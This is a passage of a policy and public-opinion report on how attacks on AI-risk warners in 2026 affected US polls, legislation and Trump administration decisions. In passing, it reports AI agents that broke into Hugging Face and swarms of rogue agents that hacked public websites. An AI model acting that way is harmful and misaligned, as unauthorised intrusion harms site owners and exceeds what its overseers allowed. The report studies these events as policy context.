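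Martinez's motive was also obvious, because the maker of the product he praised paid him. An Anthropic employee who warns that the company's work could kill everyone seems to be speaking against its interests, so the accuser has to explain how the warning could be profitable.

The experiment's implications for the "doomer" label are less clear. The label suggests poor judgement, so the nearest criticism in the table is sloppiness, which made almost no difference. Participants might have reacted much more strongly to a claim that Martinez belonged to a cult, but nobody tested that.

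An experiment on AI critics would be fairly cheap to run. With about 100 people in each group, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a funding charge if the effect size were 0.41.

### How much do the warnings themselves persuade?

An attack on a warning can only undo the warning's effect, which may be small. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that such warnings had a real but modest effect. They ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans, recruited through the research website Prolific. Each participant saw either no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits.

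People who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. There was only weak evidence for the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. It also disappeared in the larger third experiment.

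The experiments provide little evidence about the effect of the attacks, because no participant read a headline in which a president called the warnings a hoax. Researchers could quite easily add such a headline to the same design.

Warnings from lab leaders may be especially unpersuasive to conservatives. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservatives and liberals to find messages that would build support for safety rules. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about what they were hearing. The first script told them to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't.

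For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the new script was much more persuasive. The firm had also rewritten other parts of the script, for instance by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the difference. Focus groups are also too small to represent the country.

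Still, these conservatives doubted the lab leaders' warnings several weeks before Trump called the danger a hoax. Earlier attacks, such as those by David Sacks, may have contributed to their doubts, or these conservatives may simply not trust technology executives. Existential risk is also a hard subject to campaign on. *AI risk communication for public mobilization*, a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people by the European think tank CFG, found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. If campaigns about extinction fail to rouse the public, opponents' insults may therefore not be the reason.

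### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Americans were uneasy about AI long before September. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll, completed on March 3, in which 57% of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. In April, 54% of voters had an unfavourable view of AI, according to Fox News (2026). Jain (2026) reported a poll by the magazine The Argument in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. But only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

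These numbers are hard to compare because each pollster asked a different question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, collected five surveys that used random samples. In both the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offered a middle option, only 9% gave a positive answer. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 34% chose more good. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

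Roser left out polls that use panels anyone can sign up to, because that method can produce very biased results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3%. YouGov's polls draw on a panel of volunteers, so its figures deserve more caution than Quinnipiac's or Pew's.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the best picture of opinion just before September, because the same 1,241 people answered both of its surveys, first in February and March and then in June and July. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the United States went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error, but opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. Americans can therefore change their minds about AI-related issues within a few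 months, even though their general view of the technology was fairly stable.

A Pew poll published on September 16, two days after Trump's "hoax" remark, found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew did the interviews in June, though, so the figure describes opinion before the September attacks.

Concern was high in the polls that followed Coxon's resignation. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance of advanced AI destroying humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" it could. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of September that 73% were very or somewhat concerned about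 future AI threatening human survival. When asked to choose, though, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

An October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). Another October poll, by Reuters and Ipsos, found that most voters thought Trump's administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

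Trump hadn't persuaded most of the country that the danger was a hoax, but the attacks may still have had some effect. The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll might have been 80% without them. To look for an effect, we need polls that asked the same question before and after the attacks.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. The warnings and the attacks seem to have had little overall effect on that answer. But the question was only about daily life, and a person could fear that AI will cause extinction in 20 years and still find it useful today.

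Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) provides the other comparison. In September, 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably, a net favourability of −9. In the first days of October, 46% viewed it favourably and 45% unfavourably, a net of +1. Two weeks earlier, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) had described a trend in the opposite direction.

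The table lists the main polls by interview date, or by publication date where only that is known. It includes *Trump and AI*, an online poll from the days just after Trump's remark.

| Date in 2026 | Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17–March 20 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,330 adults | AI's effect on the US over ten years | 42% negative, 17% positive |
| February 27–March 3 | NBC News, 1,000 registered voters | Whether risks or benefits are greater | 57% risks, 34% benefits |
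| March 19–23 | Quinnipiac, 1,397 adults | More harm or more good in daily life | 55% harm, 34% good |
| April 17–20 | Fox News, voters | View of AI | 54% unfavourable |
| May 29–June 3 | The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% likely |
| June 16–July 19 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,320 adults | AI's effect on the US over ten years | 39% negative, 18% positive |
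| June 22–28 | Pew, 3,488 adults | More concerned or more excited | 52% concerned, 9% excited |
| September | Navigator Research | View of AI | 42% favourable, 51% unfavourable |
| Published September 16 | Politico, over 2,000 adults | Chance that AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds said at least moderate |
| September 15–16 | *Trump and AI*, 1,007 likely voters | Whether safety or innovation matters most | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
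| Published September 18 | CBS News | Whether AI will act on its own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Published September 30 | Quinnipiac University Poll, adults | Threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| October 1–5 | Navigator Research | View of AI | 46% favourable, 45% unfavourable |
| Published October 8 | AP-NORC | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast |
| October 9–13 | Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

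### How many Americans want a halt?

Many Americans hold opinions that could get them called doomers. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough for development to pause, as did 44% of Trump voters.

Support for a pause is lower than 48% when pollsters offer a milder alternative. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who agree to a pause when asked only about a pause would probably be satisfied with a slowdown, which is closer to what Amodei proposed than to what PauseAI wants. Halt advocates who cite the 48% should also mention the Quinnipiac result.

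### Did Republicans change their minds?

If the September attacks persuaded anyone, they probably persuaded Republicans, because many of the attacks came from Trump and his allies. Navigator's figures fit that idea. Republicans' net favourability towards AI fell from +17 in December 2025 to −1 in September 2026, then rose to +15 in October. Perhaps the summer's hacking incidents and the lab leaders' warnings frightened Republicans, and then Trump reassured them.

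Republicans weren't the only people who warmed to AI, however. They moved by 16 points, and the whole sample moved by 10. If Republicans made up 40% of the sample, everyone else moved by about 6 points (0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 6 = 10). Trump's attacks are unlikely to explain that part of the change, because few Democrats take their opinions from him.

The shift could also be partly chance, as the September figure may have been unusually low. Suppose each Navigator poll had 1,000 respondents, 400 of them Republicans. Even if nobody had changed their mind, net favourability in two such polls would differ by up to about 8 points overall, and 13 among Republicans, 95% of the time. Pollsters also weight their results to match the population, which adds more noise. If it added as much as in Annenberg's survey, those ranges would grow to about 11 and 17 points, slightly more than the changes Navigator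 found.

Other polls are not good evidence that Trump moved the parties apart on AI, because they asked different questions. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, a gap of 7 points. In YouGov's poll of September 18–21, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, a gap of 24 points. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a 22-point gap in June and July, when 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Trump and AI* (2026) found a gap of only 7 points when it asked likely voters on September 15 and 16 whether they cared more about safety or innovation, with 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans choosing safety.

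Republicans were not closely following Trump on AI at that point. In the same poll, 77% approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure about it. The poll was taken a day or two after Trump called the danger a hoax, so his supporters may not have had time to adopt his view. Earlier in the year, though, Republicans' opposition to data centres in their own areas had risen despite his enthusiasm for AI. It went from 39% to 54% between Annenberg's two surveys, a bigger change than among Democrats.

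Polls on which party voters trust on AI aren't a better guide. Democrats had a small, statistically uncertain lead in Fox's April poll. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on September 15 that Republicans were slightly ahead in a New York Times/Siena poll. By October, Navigator had Democrats ahead by 9 points, but 44% of people trusted neither party or didn't know. With so many undecided, different question wording could easily change the lead.

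### Do people think the lab leaders mean it?

Only 26% of Americans in Politico's poll said AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt. This is the most direct measure of how many people accept the accusation. Landymore's conclusion that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying" goes a little too far, because some of the other 74% presumably weren't sure, and others may have suspected a different motive, such as winning favourable regulation. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, it is also impossible to say whether the attacks raised the 26% figure.

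Most Americans don't trust the AI executives giving the warnings. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most voters also doubted these leaders would make decisions in society's best interests. These results don't show that people thought the warnings were dishonest, since someone might believe Altman is frightened of AI and still not want him in charge of it.

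Huang and Trump were attacking executives whom most Americans already distrusted, which may help explain why the attacks did so little to reduce concern. In the experiments by Barnes's team, accusing a scientist of fabricating the data did no more damage than pointing out a flaw in the study. The team suggested that once one criticism has destroyed people's trust, another can do little further harm. The attacks could even have increased concern, because people who think Altman and Amodei are dishonest have more reason to worry about what they are building. That fits Quinnipiac's finding that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

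Many people also didn't know whom the attacks were about. Navigator found in October that 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Amodei and 65% with Altman. If attacks on Amodei's motives made everyone who knew of him, about 17% of the public, 10 percentage points less likely to believe his warnings, the share of Americans who believe them would fall by 1.7 points. A survey like Annenberg's, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points, couldn't reliably detect that. But attacks on "doomers" in general, or on fear of AI itself, could reach people who had never heard of Amodei.

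### Why the polls cannot isolate the attacks

Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call for a slowdown, Trump's "hoax" remark and Huang's television interview all came within two weeks. Comparing a poll from August with one from October would measure the combined effect of these events, continuing coverage of the Hugging Face break-in and anything else people read about AI.

If the warnings raised concern by 6 points and the attacks lowered it by 4, pollsters would see a rise of 2 points. They would see the same rise if the warnings raised concern by 2 points and the attacks did nothing. More interviews would make the 2-point figure more precise but wouldn't show which explanation was right.

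Asking people what they had seen would help only partly, because those who follow the news closely tend to see both the warnings and the attacks. In Navigator's October poll, 71% of active news consumers were hearing negative stories about AI, compared with 60% of people who mostly come across news by chance. If active news consumers became more worried, the negative stories could be the cause, and the attacks might still have made the increase smaller.

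More Americans were also using AI regularly. Navigator found that 56% used it every week, up 7 points from December. Some may have come to like AI because it helped them at work, without having an opinion about Coxon or knowing that Trump had called the fears of Coxon and his allies a hoax.

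## Did the attacks change what policymakers say and do?

The Trump administration took up the attacks on AI's critics in September 2026, and part of its story came from investors close to the president. There is much less evidence that the attacks changed what governments did. Officials who vetoed, weakened or delayed AI rules mostly gave other reasons, such as harm to innovation and competition with China.

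### The administration's campaign in September 2026

*"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump called people who wanted to slow AI a negative force during a visit to Ireland on September 13, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. The next day Trump published six posts on his social network, Truth Social. He called fear of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he also called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Vice President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, backed him.

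The Pentagon joined in that week, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, traced the campaign's imagery to @DoWCTO, the account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. An aide may have written the post. Scribner reported that Michael himself told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

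A week later, a memo about effective altruism began circulating inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that it was written by an unnamed political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. The memo presents effective altruism as a cultish fringe that "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern about whether shrimp are conscious. It names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", it points out that Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy that worked on AI safety.

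The company and family ties are real, but Dario Amodei did not found effective altruism. The memo also lists abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds" without connecting them to him. Even if he held every view listed, that would have no bearing on whether a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet.

The memo is weaker evidence of White House policy than Trump's own posts. An outsider wrote it for Trump to read, and Curi and Caputo reported no decision that followed from it.

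### Where the language came from

The idea that alarm about AI was organised reached Trump's circle mainly through David Sacks. In November 2025, while he was still Trump's AI adviser, Sacks said that Open Philanthropy had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He blamed the difference on "propaganda money", according to Fortune. The inference is weak because the two countries also differ in their media, their economies and how freely people can criticise government policy.

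On the *All-In* episode after Coxon's resignation, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. Three days later Trump called it a "SICK conspiracy". Basu (2026) argued in *I am the Hoax Buster* that the president was attaching his own grievances to a story his Silicon Valley allies were already telling. That seems likely given the timing and how often they talk to him. Basu (2026) reported in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that Sacks co-chairs the president's science council, whose members include Marc Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and another *All-In* host, David Friedberg. A White House spokesman replied that Trump had always listened to a variety of experts.

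Trump's argument differed from Sacks's. Sacks has long accused Anthropic of wanting regulation because it would profit from it. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Both men cast doubt on the warnings, but their arguments conflict, because rules that bankrupted Anthropic would not enrich it. Trump seems to have accepted the idea of a conspiracy without the theory of regulatory capture. He has also called his opponents' claims hoaxes for a decade, so he didn't need to get that word from anyone else.

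Andreessen's influence is easier to see in policy than in vocabulary. His 2023 essay argued that speed matters most and that regulation mostly gets in the way. According to Fortune (2025), this view had sidelined concern about AI ethics and safety by July 2025. But Trump's posts contain no phrase as distinctive as Andreessen's "Baptists and bootleggers."

There is little sign that executives at frontier labs supplied the words. LeCun was comparing doomsayers to a cult long before the memo did, but anyone might choose such an obvious insult. Altman met Trump at a Republican convention in Dallas the week before the posts, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). But he endorsed Amodei's slowdown a few days later, which would be odd if he was trying to turn the president against the doomers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang is a more likely source.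 He had complained of a "doomer narrative" before September, and Trump chose to phone him on stage. But Huang's televised remark about the lab leaders' "ulterior reasons" came six days after Trump questioned their motives, so Huang may have been following the president.

The Pentagon had its own reason to attack effective altruism. In February 2026, during contract negotiations, Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude to run autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The formal designation came on March 5, AllSides reported. Hegseth complained about effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his February statement attacking Anthropic over the contract, though Forlini quotes the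 complaint alongside the Pentagon's September post. The Pentagon was therefore already using effective altruism as an insult seven months before the campaign, in a dispute that had little to do with human extinction.

Some of the people repeating these attacks online were probably paid. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had shared links from at least two dozen AI-related campaigns. Some of the articles they promoted attacked "AI doomers", but more of them called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke" or defended the administration's chip policy. The links passed through a tracking address used by Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers per click. One post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit affiliate.

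The tracking links are good evidence that someone was paying, but in most cases they don't show who. The Midas Project, which publishes Model Republic, is also a party to this dispute. The investigation covers what influencers told the public, so it can't show whether any official listened to them.

### State laws and the federal response

Opponents of California's SB 1047 used all three kinds of attack in 2024. LeCun blamed the bill on an illusion of existential risk spread by a few "delusional" think tanks. Others pointed out that one of its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety, had received money from Open Philanthropy. They also accused the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, of a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded a company that might sell the safety audits the bill would require. Hendrycks then gave up his stake.

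Governor Newsom mentioned none of this when he vetoed the bill that September. He objected in his veto message that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He thought smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, a view close to the mildest one that gets people called doomers.

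The attacks might still have influenced Newsom. Shortly before the veto, he contrasted AI's "demonstrable" risks with its "hypothetical" ones, a distinction he might well have drawn after months of hearing that extinction was a fantasy. But large technology companies, investors and members of Congress from his own party had also told him that the bill would damage California's economy. He worried publicly about a "chilling effect" on the industry, so the economic argument is the simpler explanation.

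In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Opposition to the moratorium was less complete than the vote suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed and it was clearly going to lose. Blackburn said she opposed it because states needed to be able to protect their citizens, especially children and musicians, until Congress passed its own laws. Many Republican governors also objected to losing their powers. Most of this coalition was not talking about extinction, so the "doomer" label would not have fit it well.

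Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI demanded information about Encode's funders while the bill was pending, but the best-known accusation about motives, which Sacks made against Anthropic, came two weeks after the signing. Newsom said the law balanced protecting the public with letting the industry grow. The law followed the advice of experts he had appointed after the veto, including Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. If the attacks helped kill the first bill, they also contributed to the second being weaker.

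The accusation about critics' motives came closest to becoming an official reason for policy in November 2025, when a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked to the press. The draft blamed the laws on proponents of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", almost the same words that Sacks had used about Anthropic the month before. The order Trump signed in December left the phrase out and said instead that companies faced 50 different sets of rules and that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models. But it kept the main measures, including a task force to sue states over their AI laws and a threat to withhold some broadband funding.

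The draft is strong evidence that Sacks's accusation reached the people writing policy. The main measures survived without the accusation, which suggests that the policy didn't depend on it.

Later in December, despite the order, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the AI safety bill that Alex Bores had sponsored, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Leading the Future had announced in November that it would spend heavily to keep Bores out of Congress.

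### The review that Trump shortened

In 2026 the White House briefly moved towards regulation. Anthropic's Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, which alarmed officials. In May they considered reviewing the most capable models for up to 90 days before companies released them. According to Basu, Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in AI and that the delay could help China catch up. Trump signed the resulting order in June.

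This is the clearest known case of investors and executives changing federal AI policy, and they reportedly did it with arguments about speed and China. They may also have insulted doomers in private, but their practical objection would have made sense even to an official who was worried about AI, because three months is a long time to hold back a product when a competitor releases a new one every few weeks.

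The episode also shows that the administration still responded to evidence after years of attacks on doomers, since one capable model was enough to make it consider a rule that Sacks opposed. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, said the politics had shifted his way "mostly because the capabilities are increasing", according to the Arms Control Association. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Michael said in June he was concerned about people turning AI models into weapons. In September, he called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian. These positions are compatible, because an official can worry about hackers using AI and still dismiss the idea of AI escaping human control.

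### Congress after Coxon's resignation

Coxon's warning renewed interest in several bills. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes three bipartisan efforts. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote a letter asking for a vote on a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, citing swarms of rogue agents that had hacked into public websites. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted every AI system to have a "kill switch" that a person could activate. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte were promoting a broader bill called the Frontier Act. Separately, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, was preparing his own kill-switch bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence.

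None of the Senate bills had a scheduled vote, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported that by late September, the only AI measure that could plausibly pass before the November election was a weak one about electricity costs.

Trump's "hoax" post is the clearest example of a policymaker attacking the warnings to argue against regulation. As president, he can veto a bill, and members of his party may drop one he has ridiculed. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus in Congress to his opposition.

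But even without Trump's posts, a major AI bill would have had very little chance of passing before the election. On September 13, the day before the posts, Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Early the next morning, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called agreement on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year". Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the House was about to leave for a six-week recess.

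Republicans did not all go along with the campaign either. Hawley and Blumenthal's letter became public the day after the posts, and Obernolte was still promoting his bill. The campaign may have discouraged other Republicans from joining them, but this is hard to tell because senators rarely announce a decision not to sponsor a bill.

The funding charge may do the most damage to Republicans who want regulation, because it suggests they are working for their political opponents. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. Humans First, the group behind the letter, had grown out of the Center for AI Safety, and some Trump allies wondered whether wealthy donors were secretly backing it. Jordan Schachtel, publisher of The Dossier, called the group a new "wrapper" on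 an old product, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Amy Kremer of Humans First replied that Dustin Moskovitz hadn't given the center money for several years, and that the group had separated from it before she joined.

Schachtel had a point about the group's origins, and its conservative supporters might want to know about them. But he has an interest too, as a senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which keeps its donors secret. Neither fact shows whether Bannon meant what he signed.

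The table compares the attacks made around each decision with the reasons that the people deciding gave in public.

| Decision | Attacks on supporters of regulation | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Label, motive and funding | The bill covered models by size and ignored how people used them |
| Senate vote against the moratorium, July 2025 | Not prominent | States should be able to protect children, artists and others |
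| Signing of SB 53, September 2025 | Funding, with the best-known motive charge coming later | Balance between safety and growth |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Motive, in the leaked draft | Conflicting state rules and ideological bias |
| Shorter model reviews, June 2026 | Not reported as part of the argument | Speed and competition with China |
| No House action on AI bills, September 2026 | Label, motive and funding | Johnson cited innovation, and Trump called the danger a hoax |

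Politicians don't always give their real reasons. Newsom, for example, would have gained nothing by calling the supporters of SB 1047 doomers, since many of them were his own voters. The right-hand column shows that policymakers rarely used the attacks to justify their decisions publicly, but the attacks may still have influenced them.

### The 2026 elections

An election could change policy by replacing legislators who want to regulate AI, or by frightening the ones who stay. Bores's Democratic primary in New York looks like the best test because the AI super PACs spent more there than in any other primary, but its result is weak evidence of whether voters would reject someone for being an AI doomer. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked his former job at Palantir, whose products immigration authorities use, so voters were hearing about deportations. The safety side also outspent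 its opponents.

The same problem affects other races, since many ads paid for with AI money didn't mention AI. The November midterms are even harder to interpret. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the Democrats' gains to bring tougher oversight and perhaps a federal standard, though not an end to differing state laws. Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But voters were also choosing between the parties on prices, immigration and Trump. A Democrat who wanted to regulate AI and won in a good year for Democrats might have won without mentioning it.

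Super PACs like to advertise how many of their candidates won, which is also a poor measure because a group can get a good record by backing favourites. Suppose a group backs 20 candidates, 17 of whom would have won without its help, and its money changes the result in one more race. It can truthfully claim that 18 of its 20 candidates, or 90%, won, although it made a difference in only 5% of the races.

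The spending could affect policy more by scaring legislators than by changing election results. A legislator who sees what the network spent against Bores may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble, even if Bores won. Hochul signed the bill in Albany in 2025, which suggests that the threat didn't work there, but she negotiated it down first, and the super PAC's campaign may have been one of the reasons.

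### Trump's moves in October and November

Trump soon began to act as though AI needed some control. Within a week of the "hoax" posts, he announced a new AI czar position. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. Chamath Palihapitiya, another *All-In* host, had been suggested for the czar position, so the podcast's influence over appointments seems to have had limits.

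In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He had softened his tone about the danger but had not accepted the kind of law that Hawley or Blumenthal wanted.

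These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump objects mainly to rules he doesn't control, which would fit his claim that a strong president is the only guardrail AI needs. On the day he called the danger a hoax, he also boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, according to ABC News. His government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. In November, staff at the federal centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office at the administration's request, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)).

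Trump's decision to put his intelligence director in charge of a response doesn't fit the view that AI is harmless. He would have had little reason to do so if he had fully believed his allies' claim that the alarm was manufactured.

### Had officials already made up their minds?

Trump opposed AI regulation well before the September campaign. When he returned to office in January 2025, ten months before Sacks was complaining about "propaganda money", he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI oversight. Basu concluded that Trump had been "an AI accelerationist from the start", attracted by the race with China, the data centres and a booming stock market. Given those priorities, he would probably have rejected Amodei's slowdown whatever his allies called it.

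Other officials reached the same conclusion without the insults. Ten days after Trump's posts, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the Pentagon's top AI officer had rejected calls for a slowdown because "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This argument concerns what China would do if American labs slowed down. Amodei could answer it, for example by pointing out that he also wanted an understanding with authoritarian governments.

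The administration had not fully settled its position, however. It had considered pre-release reviews in May, and in September officials were quietly divided over whether to rein in AI, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). A story about a paid conspiracy could help one side by giving the president a reason to ignore the other. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks was still promoting that story two days after Trump's posts, when he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Records of what advisers told Trump that week could show whether the story influenced him.

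The officials' earlier opposition wasn't independent of the investors either. Sacks, who made some of the attacks, had also helped write Trump's original AI agenda. There is good evidence that he influenced the policy, but he did so from inside the White House, and later through his access to the president, with arguments about China, start-ups and the speed of progress. With that much access, he might have got the same results without using the word "doomer".
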